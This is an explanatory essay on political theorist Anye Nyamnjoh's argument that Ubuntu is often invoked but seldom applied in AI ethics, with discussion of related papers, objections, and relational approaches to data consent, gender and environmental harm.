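# Anye Nyamnjoh on Ubuntu, personhood and the ethics of AI

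## Who Anye Nyamnjoh is, and what Ubuntu means

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh is a political theorist at the University of Cape Town who studies what African thought can contribute to the ethics of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. His main subject in AI ethics is Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition that puts interdependence at the centre of moral life. People often sum it up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". A number of writers on AI have turned to Ubuntu as an alternative to Western ethics, which they find too focused on the individual. Nyamnjoh welcomes this interest but thinks that many of these writers mention Ubuntu without applying it.

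Anye Nyamnjoh describes himself on his University of Cape Town profile as a political theorist interested in African political thought, intellectual history and the politics of producing knowledge in and about Africa. He writes that he wants African scholarship to inform the concepts people use when they deliberate about ethics, such as personhood, justice and moral responsibility. His doctorate is in politics and international studies, but the profile lists him as a neuroethics researcher in the Department of Medicine because he is a senior research officer at the EthicsLab, which belongs to that department and is based in the university's Neuroscience Institute. The EthicsLab applies the African humanities to the ethics of new health technologies.

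Nyamnjoh's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Decolonisation, Africanisation, and Epistemic Citizenship in post-Rhodes Must Fall South African Universities* (2022), is not about AI, but it helps explain his later work. It examines the arguments that followed Rhodes Must Fall, the student movement that began in Cape Town in 2015 with a demand to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes, including whether decolonising a university means making it more African. In an earlier talk on the same research, *Is Decolonization Africanization?*, he said it is tempting to treat the two words as synonyms. The problem with doing so is that someone then has to decide who counts as African. At Cape Town and Stellenbosch he found people who hoped for an inclusive African identity, but also disputes about who was being excluded by race, nation or indigeneity. He therefore came to AI ethics already wary of arguments that rely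 on something being African. *The right to belong imperfectly*, his June 2026 essay in Africa Is a Country, is also about belonging, and discusses how xenophobia in South Africa makes a foreigner's wrongdoing mean more than a citizen's.

Anye Nyamnjoh shares a surname with Francis Nyamnjoh, a better-known scholar who works in the same building. Francis is a professor of anthropology at Cape Town and co-director of the EthicsLab, and he writes on incompleteness and conviviality. The article *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* quotes his definition of incompleteness as a way of understanding a world in which being incomplete is normal for everyone. The definition includes people's relationships with non-humans, "natural and artificial". A reader who confuses the two men could easily credit Anye Nyamnjoh with Francis's theory of relations between humans and machines.

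### What he has written on AI

Nyamnjoh has published little on AI so far. Two short essays, one article for the university's news site and a seminar abstract, all from between July 2025 and July 2026, can be read together in half an hour. He seems to have published no journal article or book chapter on AI. His journal publications deal with Africanisation and with epistemic injustice (roughly, wronging people in their capacity as knowers) in global health ethics.

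The first essay, *Beyond a buzzword* (Nyamnjoh, 2025), is the most important. In it, Nyamnjoh examines how scholars of AI ethics use Ubuntu and asks what difference it makes to their conclusions. The essay came out on 6 July 2025 on Afrika Techno Policy, a blog about AI, law and political economy, and the EthicsLab republished it that September.

Nyamnjoh was due to give a seminar to the philosophy department at Stellenbosch on 22 October 2025. In the abstract, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics* (2025), he is more openly political. He objects that debates about AI often reduce Africa's contribution to "a singular invocation of Ubuntu", warns of tokenism, and proposes to use Ubuntu to "shift power" and to examine systemic inequities. The abstract only outlines his argument, and he has not published the talk.

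The third piece is *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa*, a University of Cape Town news article of 2 December 2025 about the programme he runs. The fourth is *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, which he wrote with Scott Timcke, another political theorist, for Africa Is Country, an online magazine of politics and culture. The magazine published it on 7 July 2026, and the EthicsLab posted a copy about two weeks later. Nyamnjoh and Timcke sort the ways people talk about AI in Africa into eight "frames", one of which is Ubuntu.

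Other essays about AI on the EthicsLab's site could be mistaken for his. *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) is about what people lose when they hand over memory and reasoning to machines. *Generative AI, Authorship, and the Dialectics of Imitation* (2026) discusses a Chilean producer's AI-made song in the style of Bad Bunny, and *Generative AI* (2026) is about when copying feeds a culture and when it pollutes it. Neither the essays nor the lab's list of articles names an author, so there are no grounds for attributing them to Nyamnjoh. The university's events calendar also names no speaker for an August 2024 lecture called "Ubuntu and Technology: Preliminary Reflections", so there are no grounds for attributing that to him either.

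### The EthicsLab programme and its retreats

Much of Nyamnjoh's job is bringing people together. He coordinates the EthicsLab's Research Development Programme, funded by Wellcome, the British health research foundation. The programme covers AI, genomics and neuroscience, and offers scholars and artists research residencies, small grants and the chance to speak in webinars. One webinar panel discussed whether emerging technologies are colonial. In another session, Yousif Hassan, who studies AI and development in Africa, spoke about the political imagination behind African hopes for AI.

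The programme also holds retreats. Its first on AI, at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study from 28 to 30 October 2024, brought together scholars from Africa and Latin America, including both Nyamnjohs. According to the EthicsLab's *Artificial Intelligence as Worldmaking* (2024), the participants treated AI as an assemblage, meaning a structure of connected institutions, values, interests, techniques and infrastructure. They discussed data centres and supply chains as well as ideas, and asked when AI could be emancipatory and when it only reinforces existing inequities.

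A year later the lab and the university's English department took writers, artists and literary scholars to Boschendal, in the winelands, for a three-day retreat on AI and the imagination. The EthicsLab's *When imagination becomes the site of ethics* (2025) describes the retreat. Participants wrote their own endings to AI-generated story openings, then discussed the moral work of deciding how a story ends. In a "paint-and-sip" session they compared their own sketches with AI-generated interpretations, looking for places where the AI had flattened or misread a drawing. In August 2026 the EthicsLab co-hosted another retreat, on who is responsible when AI causes harm.

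Ubuntu is only part of this. The events calendar for 2025 and 2026 also has sessions on Ifá (a Yoruba system of divination) and the definition of computation, on African practices of repair and salvage, and on African feminist approaches to data governance. That range is consistent with the objection Nyamnjoh made at Stellenbosch to reducing African ethics to a single word.

### Ethics as worldmaking

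The programme's unifying idea is that ethics is "worldmaking". In the December 2025 article, Nyamnjoh writes that ethics is a way of thinking about how people live well together, and not only a list of rules. He adds that technologies both influence the future and help to compose the moral, political and social worlds that people already live in. If both claims are right, someone judging a technology has to ask what kind of world it helps to bring about, who flourishes in it and who ends up at its margins.

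Suppose a clinic switches to booking appointments through a chatbot that works well in English and badly in Zulu. A reviewer with a checklist would ask whether the system keeps patients' data safe and how often it books the wrong day. The worldmaking question is what kind of clinic this becomes and which patients stop coming.

The article's most quotable line comes from Jantina de Vries, the director of the EthicsLab, who said: "Ethics, for us, is not a checklist; it is a practice of worldmaking." Hassan credits the lab with helping to make African intellectual traditions foundational to discussions of AI governance, and Mapule Mohulatsi, a lecturer in literature, calls working with the team liberating. Both compliments come from people who have taken part. In his own text, an invitation to apply to a programme he runs, Nyamnjoh sets out an outlook but does not try to defend it against a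 sceptic. A sceptic might well say that every technology since the plough has been "worldmaking" in this sense, and that the word alone does not help anyone decide what to build or forbid.

In the Africa Is a Country essay, Nyamnjoh and Timcke give a partial answer by describing how the making happens. People talk about AI in Africa within a frame, a picture of what the continent is and what the technology is for. Each frame leads people to notice some things and overlook others. Institutions then develop to serve what people notice, and the rest stays ignored.

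Nyamnjoh and Timcke call their first example "African renaissance 2.0" and find it in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. In this frame, AI lets the continent skip slow industrialisation. Planners who adopt it focus on capacity and competitiveness, and overlook debt and dependence on infrastructure that others own. A second frame presents Africans as people exposed to surveillance and bias. It leads towards data protection, but it portrays Africa mainly as a place that needs protecting. The anti-colonial frame is about Africa supplying minerals, outsourced labour and data while the value accumulates elsewhere. The sovereignty frame is about whether African states control the infrastructure and the rules. The remaining four are Ubuntu, justice for African languages, the market, and frugal local invention. Nyamnjoh and Timcke do not choose among the frames. They expect them to mix,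 and think that what matters is which ones dominate as the mixture becomes part of law and infrastructure.

This claim is more definite than the slogan, and one could check it, for instance by comparing a national AI strategy with the agencies and budgets that followed. Nyamnjoh and Timcke point to documents in which a frame is visible, but they do not trace any frame through to an institution, so for now the mechanism is a plausible hypothesis.

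### Ubuntu and the terms around it

The saying that a person is a person through other persons makes two claims. The first is that people become who they are through others, from whom they learn to speak, work and judge. The second is that people should put solidarity and care for those others first. Nyamnjoh finds that writers on AI invoke both claims, usually together. The second does not simply follow from the first, since a slave-owner also depends on other people. Getting from dependence to solidarity requires some account of which relationships are good.

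When there is a death in a village, for example, neighbours bring food and sit with the family. By the standards of Ubuntu, someone who stays at home when he could easily have come has fallen short as a person, and not only missed a chance to be kind.

Scholars disagree about how much Ubuntu can contribute to AI ethics. Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024), in *The Ubuntu Way*, want it included in the ethical frameworks that govern AI in health research, because they think existing frameworks rely on Western individualism and may not suit African communities. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, also worries that the debate is Western-centred, but examines how far Ubuntu helps to correct this.

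Ubuntu is a kind of relational ethics, meaning an ethics that begins from relationships and mutual obligations. Another kind is feminist care ethics, which grew out of reflection on looking after dependent people. Relational ethics is usually opposed to liberal individualism, the view that the basic unit of ethics and politics is the individual, with personal rights and free choice.

An elderly woman deciding whether to have a risky operation illustrates the difference between liberal individualism and a relational outlook. For a liberal individualist, the doctor should explain the risks, make sure nobody is pressuring her, and do as she chooses, though her children may advise her. A doctor with a relational outlook would also want to know who will nurse her afterwards and what she and her children owe one another, and might include the family in the conversation from the start. The first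 approach can leave her alone with a decision that will shape several lives, while the second can give relatives power over her decision when they have their own reasons for wanting or opposing the operation. Both approaches can recognize her love for her children and respect her wishes, but they differ over where to begin and what settles the matter when the family is divided.

In everyday English, "person" mostly means a human being, and philosophers in the Western tradition often use it for any being with full moral standing. Much African philosophy treats personhood as something people also achieve, by degrees, through how they treat others. Neighbours may say that a man who cheats his relatives is "not a person", even though they know he is human.

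A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which means it can be wronged. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas kicking the neighbour's chair to pieces wrongs only the neighbour. Someone can have moral status with little or no personhood in the achieved sense. It would be wrong to torture the cheat even though he has little of this personhood, and one can wrong a newborn even though she has not achieved any yet.

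Nyamnjoh has human beings in mind when he writes about personhood and AI. In their Africa Is a Country essay, he and Timcke write that the Ubuntu frame centres on the "person-in-community", someone partly constituted by relations of solidarity and mutual recognition, whom they contrast with the isolated holder of rights. They add that the frame, at its strongest, raises the question of what kind of human subject AI presupposes and produces. Other philosophers have used African ideas to try to answer whether a chatbot or a robot could be a person or be wronged, but Nyamnjoh has published no view on this.

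## Nyamnjoh's argument that Ubuntu is often named but not used

In *Beyond a buzzword*, his July 2025 essay for Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh describes a pattern in much of the writing on Ubuntu and AI. An author begins with the harms of AI: bias, lost privacy, dependency, the exclusion of African voices, and data colonialism, in which outside companies and states take data from poorer regions much as colonial powers took other resources. Nyamnjoh agrees with these diagnoses and calls them crucial. The author then introduces Ubuntu as a counterpoint to Western individualism. Nyamnjoh writes that the discussion often stalls at this point. The author affirms care, solidarity, harmony and shared responsibility but does not work out what anyone should decide differently as a result.

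Nyamnjoh assumes, mostly without saying so, that a moral idea contributes to a debate only if it changes the analysis. He finds that authors rarely explain how Ubuntu alters our understanding of the unequal power between those who collect data and those whom the data describe, and rarely derive a different institution or rule from it. They also tend not to compare it with ideas already in use, such as fairness, sustainability and responsibility, to find out whether it would lead to a different response to the economics and politics of AI. This comparison is the hardest demand to meet, because almost everyone in AI ethics already favours care and shared responsibility in some form, and an author who derives only those from Ubuntu gives them no reason to change their views.

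Nyamnjoh concludes that writers often treat Ubuntu as "a general ethical orientation rather than a critical method". Suppose a phone-based lender in Nairobi sets a woman's credit limit partly by how reliably the people she calls repay their own loans. A writer who treats Ubuntu as an orientation would urge the lender to show solidarity, and the lender could agree without changing anything. Using Ubuntu as a method would require the writer to examine the scoring rule. In a way the lender does treat the woman as a person through other persons, so Ubuntu does not obviously count against the rule. The writer would have to explain why judging her by her contacts' debts abuses those relationships, when a village savings club also relies on members vouching for one another. Perhaps the difference is that club members choose one another and share the losses. In that case, a lender should judge a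 borrower by her contacts only if they have agreed to guarantee the loan. An auditor who only compared the lender's error rates across social groups would not arrive at this requirement.

Nyamnjoh ends the essay with questions that can be used to test any text that invokes Ubuntu. Does the author use it to reframe what is ethically at stake? Does the author propose alternative forms of reasoning, obligation or governance? Does the author challenge the authority of the dominant frameworks? Or does the word only signal pluralism and Africanness? He does not explain whether answering yes to one of the first three questions is enough to pass. Governance is the easiest to check, because a reader can look for a decision that would come out differently. Deciding whether an author has reframed the stakes takes much more judgement.

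### From ethics washing to political resistance

About eight months before the AI essay, Nyamnjoh's *Ethics Washing* (2024) made a similar charge against two named scholars, Shozi and Thaldar. They had appealed to Ubuntu to support their argument that future generations should have equal access to heritable genome editing (changes to DNA that a person's descendants inherit). Nyamnjoh accused them of using ethical language superficially to legitimise a liberal agenda.

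Nyamnjoh objects that Shozi and Thaldar rest the entitlement to genome editing on an assertion that community binds past, present and future generations. Phila Msimang, beginning from the duty to be a good ancestor, had used Ubuntu to question technologies that might harm future generations. If the same idea of community can support genome editing and also count against it, the idea alone cannot settle the matter, and each side must explain how it gets from the idea to its conclusion. Nyamnjoh does not say who is right. The University of Cape Town's *Let’s not move fast and break things* (2025) repeats the charge. It also warns that such appeals to culture may leave South Africans with weaker protection than other people, if a special South African ethic makes risky research permissible in their country.

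In *Ethics Washing*, Nyamnjoh also lists other fields where scholars have applied Ubuntu, including AI ethics, the moral standing of humanoid robots and the morality of elephants, and says some of this work has the same fault. He is milder in his later essay on AI, where he does not accuse the unnamed scholars he criticises of hiding an agenda. A scholar could fit the pattern he describes and still be sincere.

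In the abstract for his Stellenbosch seminar, Nyamnjoh grants that invoking Ubuntu may give African thought some legitimacy in debates about AI, despite the risk of tokenism. His subtitle, "From cultural representation to political resistance", suggests that he wants to use Ubuntu to question who holds power over AI and who loses by it, rather than just add an African value to a list of principles. The abstract gives no examples, so it is hard to tell what a health ministry buying a foreign diagnostic system, for example, would have to do differently.

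Nyamnjoh's aim of using Ubuntu to shift power is in some tension with *Ethics Washing*, where he objects to people who use Ubuntu to validate conclusions they had already reached. Someone who sets out to shift power has also chosen a conclusion in advance. Nyamnjoh could reply that a political aim is fine as long as one argues for it. That seems right, but then he too needs to explain how a different distribution of power follows from human interdependence.

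### Two papers put to the test

Nyamnjoh's essay mentions neither of the following papers, so the verdicts on them are not his.

In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) write that Congolese cobalt goes into computer chips and African data trains algorithms, while African voices are absent from decisions about where the technology is going. Among the excluded, they distinguish people who appear in no database, people only partly represented in the data, and people who are in the databases but too poor to interest companies or governments. They propose using Ubuntu in "an inclusive approach for the implementation of the universal AI ethics principles". They explicitly consider whether Ubuntu should replace or reinforce those principles, and conclude that it reinforces them by supplying virtues, procedures and desired outcomes.

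They do reframe the stakes by presenting unfair AI as the latest in a series of exclusions that goes back to slavery and colonialism. But this argument rests on the history and would be just as strong without the word Ubuntu. On governance, they recommend asking Africans how, and on what terms, they want to be included. They also mention a collective rights approach without specifying which rights a community would hold, or against whom. They come closest to a new concept in a passage on autonomy taken from the philosopher Ikuenobe, in which the community helps a person to choose freely. That idea could lead to a different procedure for consent, but they don't develop it. They keep the current principles, although they object that mostly Western institutions wrote them.

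By Nyamnjoh's test, most of the paper treats Ubuntu as an orientation. Gwagwa and colleagues even expect a "practical and symbolic benefit" from relying on a value from the world's poorest region. But dismissing the paper as a mere signal would be unfair. Its purpose is to bring Africans into the discussion, and it could do that without offering a new theory.

Odero and colleagues do better, because they set conditions that a research project could fail to meet. Their framework's four principles are that researchers should be open with the community, support its members, choose projects that empower it and involve it in decisions. Much of their discussion matches Ubuntu to familiar principles such as justice and transparency, but two recommendations go further. They say that research "should only be conducted if there is infrastructure in place" to share the resulting technology fairly, and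 that consent often requires "communal approval and the endorsement of local gatekeepers" as well as the individual's agreement.

A team might want to train a tuberculosis-screening model on X-rays from a mobile unit, in a district whose own clinics have no X-ray machine. Even if every patient had signed a consent form and the data were secure, a committee that followed Odero and colleagues would refuse permission until the district had the means to use the result. Their condition would therefore change the decision, which is what Nyamnjoh asks for, but it is less clear that Ubuntu is responsible for the change. Odero and colleagues also connect the condition with justice and cite UNESCO in support, and a committee with a demanding view of justice could impose it without knowing about Ubuntu.

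Community consent is closer to a real reframing because it changes who has to agree. But Odero and colleagues call the vagueness of "community" the biggest limitation of Ubuntu, since the word could mean a local, national or international group. They add that people historically often limited Ubuntu to their own or related ethnic groups and regarded outsiders as less human. A Johannesburg hospital with patients from all over southern Africa would not know whose approval to seek, or what to do when the gatekeepers agree and a patient refuses. Odero and colleagues accept that individual choice sometimes matters more than the community's, but they give no rule for deciding when.

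One of the paper's published peer reviews is close to Nyamnjoh's complaint. Ali Husnain, who approved the paper with reservations, objected that it keeps describing Ubuntu as aligned with international principles without showing how Ubuntu goes beyond them, and that it lacks practical guidance. James Shaw, who approved it without reservations, thought that Odero and colleagues had understated the value of Ubuntu, which he sees as joining otherwise disconnected principles around the good of the community. This is a good argument for the value of an orientation, since a shared purpose could help a committee when privacy conflicts with public benefit. But the argument needs a worked example of such a conflict to be convincing, and neither Shaw nor the paper gives one.

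The two papers also differ on what Ubuntu implies. Odero and colleagues associate it with "the greatest good for the greatest number", the slogan of utilitarianism, while Gwagwa and colleagues describe African ethicists as rejecting utilitarianism. In practice, a health service might save the most lives by putting its AI tools in cities and neglecting remote villages. A utilitarian could approve of that, but someone who puts solidarity first might not.

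### Yilma's doubts about the concept

Yilma, of the University of Leeds, thinks the concept itself is partly to blame. In Yilma's view, Ubuntu has no clear set of principles, is not clear enough to guide work on AI, and does not represent the whole continent. Yilma finds the list of ideals in the paper by Gwagwa and colleagues (solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus) too generic, and sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is distinctively African. Engineers have methods for designing values into technology, but someone must first state the value clearly, and a developer cannot work out what to build from "a person is a person through others". That proverb became the popular description of Ubuntu only in the early 1990s. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the present one does not.

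Yilma also examined the five national AI strategies available in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contains ideas close to Ubuntu, and it does not use the word. The African Union's 2024 strategy names Ubuntu, but only as a value that future guidelines should "respect". Yilma suspects that its drafters saw AI as a threat to African values and did not mean to build an ethics from them. The sample is small and leaves out Algeria and Senegal, which published their strategies only in French. Government officials led the drafting, so Ubuntu's absence may reflect their priorities more than any weakness in the idea. Still, the survey suggests that academic enthusiasm for Ubuntu had barely reached the people writing policy.

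Yilma and Nyamnjoh therefore agree that invoking Ubuntu has achieved less than its advocates hoped, but they favour different remedies. Yilma wants Africans to define their AI ethics and specify how its principles apply. Nyamnjoh wrote in *Ethics Washing* that Ubuntu has no single, definitive interpretation. De Vries, in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, worries that Ubuntu would lose its critical power if it became a fixed formula. Yilma has a point, because a regulator cannot enforce a principle that nobody will define. But an author can state one interpretation and argue from it without claiming to speak for the whole tradition.

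*Ubuntu, umuntu and ubuntu*, for example, is a reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi, two critics of Ubuntu. Yilma cites with approval their argument that industry and modernity have displaced the setting in which Ubuntu once existed. The paper distinguishes Ubuntu, the philosophy, from ubuntu, a virtue, and umuntu, a human being with dignity. On this interpretation, people ought to perfect themselves by developing the virtue. This theory is specific enough to disagree with, but it is about how a person should live, and someone would still have to derive rules for a company or a ministry from it.

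### Objections to Nyamnjoh's argument

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Nyamnjoh's essay, but there are several possible objections to it. The most damaging is that he gives too little evidence. He writes that "many texts" fit his pattern but names none of them. The only work he names is one he mostly praises, for its treatment of gender and the environment. Without a count, a reader cannot tell whether the pattern covers most of the literature or a third of it.

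Other scholars have formed a similar impression. De Vries wrote in 2024 that papers on Ubuntu, including some about AI and big data, make applying it seem "almost formulaic", but she directs the lab where Nyamnjoh works, so her agreement is not independent. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, who work elsewhere, call the existing treatments of Ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial" in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), but they do not count papers either. The 2026 review *Whose responsibility?* cites eight works for the complaint that global AI ethics lacks African values, which gives some idea of how common the complaint is but not of what each author then does with those values. Nyamnjoh's "often" remains an informed impression until somebody does a proper count, which would not be difficult. Two people could read every paper on Ubuntu and AI and mark whether it identifies a decision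 that Ubuntu would change.

One could also say that he is impatient. Gwagwa and colleagues wrote that discussion of AI ethics in Africa had "only just begun", and somebody has to propose a value before anyone can apply it. Amugongo and colleagues show a possible next step by fitting Ubuntu into the ordinary stages of software development. One of their examples is a tool that advises doctors on antibiotics. Communities would vet the system and give collective consent, in addition to each patient's own. Doctors, pharmacists and patients would decide together what counts as success, for instance fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment.

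These are changes in governance, so Amugongo and colleagues pass that part of the test. Other items on their list, such as regular audits and a way to return to an earlier version of the software, would be in any competent developer's plan. They also adapt the dominant tools because they think replacing them is infeasible, so they hardly challenge the authority of existing frameworks. It would be a mistake to mark them down for this if a modest improvement is all that a hospital can get.

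A third complaint is that Nyamnjoh holds Ubuntu to a standard that Western principles do not meet. Gwagwa and colleagues cite a survey by Jobin and others, which found that AI guidelines converge on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differ widely on what these mean and how to implement them. Amugongo and colleagues point out that an explanation of an AI system's output can satisfy a regulator but be unintelligible to the person the output affects. Odero and colleagues concede that abstract principles, including Ubuntu, give little guidance in practice.

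It would be a double standard to drop Ubuntu for being vague but keep fairness, which is also vague. This is a problem for Yilma, who makes clarity a condition for using Ubuntu at all, more than for Nyamnjoh, who wants people to go on using it. Nyamnjoh's complaint is that authors introduce Ubuntu as a correction to Western ethics but don't show what it corrects. Researchers have also spent years developing measurements and audits for fairness, though the results are disputable, while comparable work on Ubuntu has hardly started.

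Finally, Ubuntu might be worth invoking even where it changes no conclusion. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 article on clinical AI in Africa, describes a case in which a system correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends the standard treatment, but ignores family obligations, religious commitments and whether the patient can keep to the treatment. From an Ubuntu perspective, accuracy alone does not make the recommendation good. A conscientious doctor trained anywhere would probably agree, so Ubuntu adds little here by Nyamnjoh's test, which compares it with existing frameworks. But if nurses at a clinic in Limpopo questioned the system's advice more readily when their manager explained the reason in terms they grew up with, their patients would benefit in a way that Nyamnjoh's test would not measure.

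## Where Nyamnjoh thinks Ubuntu changes the analysis: data, gender and the environment

Nyamnjoh thinks some writers have made real use of Ubuntu in writing about privacy, the position of women and environmental harm. In his Afrika Techno Policy essay, he calls these "notable exceptions" to the pattern he criticises. He argues most fully about privacy, where he argues for relational ethics in general as well as for Ubuntu.

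### Why one person's consent is not enough

Nyamnjoh starts from what he calls the dominant liberal model of data governance. In this model, privacy is a personal right to control access to one's data, and consent is a single transaction that makes collecting the data legitimate. A hospital or company explains what it wants to do, and if the person agrees, it can go ahead on those terms. The model assumes that people with enough information can choose freely how others use their data.

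Nyamnjoh gives three reasons why individuals cannot fully exercise data rights alone. The social reason is that data about one person affects other people. The epistemic reason is that researchers gain knowledge by finding patterns in many people's pooled records, so that knowledge is a collective product. The political reason is that data use often reinforces existing inequalities.

Suppose Nomsa, a teacher in a small Eastern Cape town, gives a saliva sample to a study of kidney disease. A university runs the study with a foreign company, which will use the samples to train a system that predicts who will fall ill. Nomsa carries a gene variant that raises the risk. She almost certainly inherited it from a parent, so her brother Sipho, who has never heard of the study, has at least an even chance of carrying it too. The company needs thousands of samples because it could learn very little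 from Nomsa's alone. Once it has trained the system, she cannot undo the result by withdrawing. If the study shows that the variant is common in the town, an insurer might raise premiums for everyone who lives there, including residents who refused to take part.

Under the liberal model, Nomsa decides whether to give a sample. The researchers owe her an honest explanation, secure storage and a chance to withdraw. They have no consent-based duties to Sipho or the neighbours, because they took no samples from them.

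Nyamnjoh wants to rethink privacy as "relational integrity". Ethical use of data would then depend on "collective processes of responsibility, oversight, and mutual recognition" instead of isolated permissions. In Nomsa's town, this would probably mean that residents discuss the study before it begins and that a body they trust supervises it afterwards, since much of the harm would come from later uses of the data. The researchers might owe Sipho a way to find out his risk, or not to, if he prefers. They might also owe the town a guarantee that insurers will not get the results, and free screening if the company develops a product to sell.

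Nyamnjoh's essay offers no rule for deciding who must agree or who counts as the "community". If Nomsa had twenty close relatives, each with a veto and an independent 5% chance of refusing, all twenty would agree only about 36% of the time. The community could be the town, a clan spread over several provinces, or everyone with kidney disease. Nyamnjoh has studied disputes about belonging, so he would know that a Zimbabwean nurse who has lived in the town for ten years might be left out.

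A liberal could also reply that ethics requires more than consent. Liberals have long accepted that the state may restrict one person's freedom to prevent harm to another, and a liberal government could forbid insurers to use genetic findings. Nyamnjoh's argument is therefore a good objection to policies that rely entirely on individual consent, but it does not refute a liberalism with strong regulation. His three reasons also support different remedies. The effect on relatives is a reason to inform them, or perhaps to give them a say. The collective origin of the knowledge is a reason to share the benefits. If a use of data would make the poor poorer, that is a reason to forbid it even if most of the town has agreed.

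### Data colonialism and the data commons

Nyamnjoh connects this argument to data colonialism, a term that Couldry and Mejias introduced. Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, discusses it in her chapter of *Trustworthy AI* (edited by Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2025). She argues that companies sell African countries technology as a solution to their social problems while leaving them dependent on foreign software and infrastructure.

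Nyamnjoh adds that individual consent makes extraction easier, calling it "a contractual license to extract". The company in the example approaches people one at a time. Nomsa's record is worth almost nothing on its own, so she has no bargaining power. After several thousand signatures, the company has a valuable dataset and can show that it had permission for every record. Someone who only looked for stolen personal data would find nothing wrong. Nyamnjoh argues that once we see the people in the data as socially embedded, individual consent can no longer justify taking it across borders when doing so has wide-reaching effects.

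This is a good argument, but collective consent can also be used to justify extraction. In 1888 agents of Cecil Rhodes obtained mining rights over much of what is now Zimbabwe through a document signed by one king, Lobengula, who soon said they had deceived him. A community that owns its data can sell it. Nyamnjoh writes approvingly of "collective ownership", so he needs a further principle to explain why the owners should not treat the data as a commodity.

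Nyamnjoh reports that some authors have proposed a data commons grounded in Ubuntu, in which people share data and govern it through cooperation and care. He does not name these authors or describe the rules they propose. In another chapter of the book by Eke and colleagues, Munetsi proposes a commons for African AI and digital resources more generally, and gives some idea of how it might work. Local groups would adapt existing technology to their own needs, national institutions would combine the results, and regional bodies would coordinate across borders.

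Munetsi builds on Nhimbe rather than Ubuntu. Nhimbe is a custom in which neighbours help one another plough, build or harvest for free, and share food, songs and drink. This can work in a village partly because everyone sees who turns up, and a neighbour who never helps can expect no help with his own harvest. A drug company in Basel needs no such help in the Eastern Cape, so if Nomsa's town put its samples into a commons, it would need contracts and penalties for outsiders, which care alone does not provide.

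Munetsi also repeats a warning that a central authority may take over participatory movements, that the movements may fail to coordinate at all, or that a small group of activists may start to serve its own interests. Data storage is another problem. Ruttkamp-Bloem points out that most African investors cannot afford to build data centres, so governments often turn to large technology companies or to foreign investors such as China. A town could then formally own its data while a foreign company owned the servers.

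### A feminist correction of Ubuntu

Nyamnjoh takes his other two examples from Modestha Mensah, a philosopher who has taught at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who directs the Institute for Science and Ethics in Bonn. He cites "Mensah & van Wynsberghe (2025)" for both without giving a title. The feminist example matches their article *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics*. The environmental example, which is about African AI policy, could come from the same article or another.

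Mensah had been working on the subject for some time. In *Feminist African Ethics for sustainable AI* (2024), Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) announced a talk she was to give in June 2024. According to the announcement, she would describe Africa's part in making, using and disposing of AI technology, discuss how vulnerable African women are to its social and environmental effects, and propose an ethics of care, responsibility and communality.

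According to Nyamnjoh, Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue that debates about sustainable AI often ignore the lives of African women, who bear a disproportionate share of the burdens. Mines and e-waste sites often displace or harm women who farm and look after others in rural communities. Payberah's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, a short introduction to three papers for a reading circle, adds health risks and unpaid labour to these burdens. In Payberah's summary, Mensah and van Wynsberghe conclude that any judgement of whether AI is truly sustainable must consider unequal power and women's care work as well as emissions and e-waste.

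Mensah and van Wynsberghe also criticise Ubuntu itself. Nyamnjoh reports that they examine how patriarchal interpretations of it may keep women marginalised. Suppose a company wants to mine lithium for batteries under the fields beside a village. The elders, all men, agree to give up the fields in exchange for a clinic. When a widow who farms one of the plots objects, they tell her that she is disturbing the community's harmony. They may be right if Ubuntu is mainly about harmony, but on a feminist interpretation they have wronged her, because the village depends on the food she grows and the grandchildren she minds, and nobody consulted her. On this interpretation, the company would have to negotiate with the people who work the land as well as those who control it.

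In Nyamnjoh's view, their contribution is to use African feminist ethics to rework Ubuntu into a framework that pays attention to gendered power and to what people owe one another in a particular context. This would change the decision about the mine, so it meets his standard for reframing. But most of the correction seems to come from feminism, and someone could insist on consulting the widow without mentioning Ubuntu. A defender could answer that the correction comes from inside the tradition, because if people become persons through one another, men who live off a woman's work and deny her a say are failing by Ubuntu's own standard.

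The African feminists Omotoso and Adomako Ampofo (2025), in an editorial for the journal *Feminist Africa*, also object to treating the ethics of care as an "unquestionable elixir" for oppression. The widow already does more than her share of caring, and an ethics that mainly praised care might leave her with even more. Emphasizing vulnerability can also mislead. In a webinar described in the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa refused to treat Africa as merely a place where technology does harm, and presented African feminist thought as a source of criticism and political alternatives. The widow may well know more than the company's consultants about what the village would lose if its fields were gone.

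### Environmental harm and ethical dumping

According to Nyamnjoh, Mensah and van Wynsberghe criticise African AI policy for its Eurocentric foundations and for an idea of sustainability that puts growth and technical management first. People in AI ethics often describe environmental harm as emissions, unsustainable energy use or resource depletion. Mensah and van Wynsberghe use Ubuntu to also describe it as a "cosmological transgression", a break in the spiritual and relational order. In this view, nature is alive and belongs to a chain of relations that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so people have a moral and spiritual duty to care for it.

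This could make a difference to planning a data centre. Suppose a company wants to cool its servers with water from a river and offers to restore a wetland in another province to make up for it. If the river matters only for the water it supplies, the offer might be a fair exchange, at least for the country as a whole. But if the residents have duties to this particular river and to the ancestors buried beside it, restoring a wetland elsewhere does not fulfil those duties.

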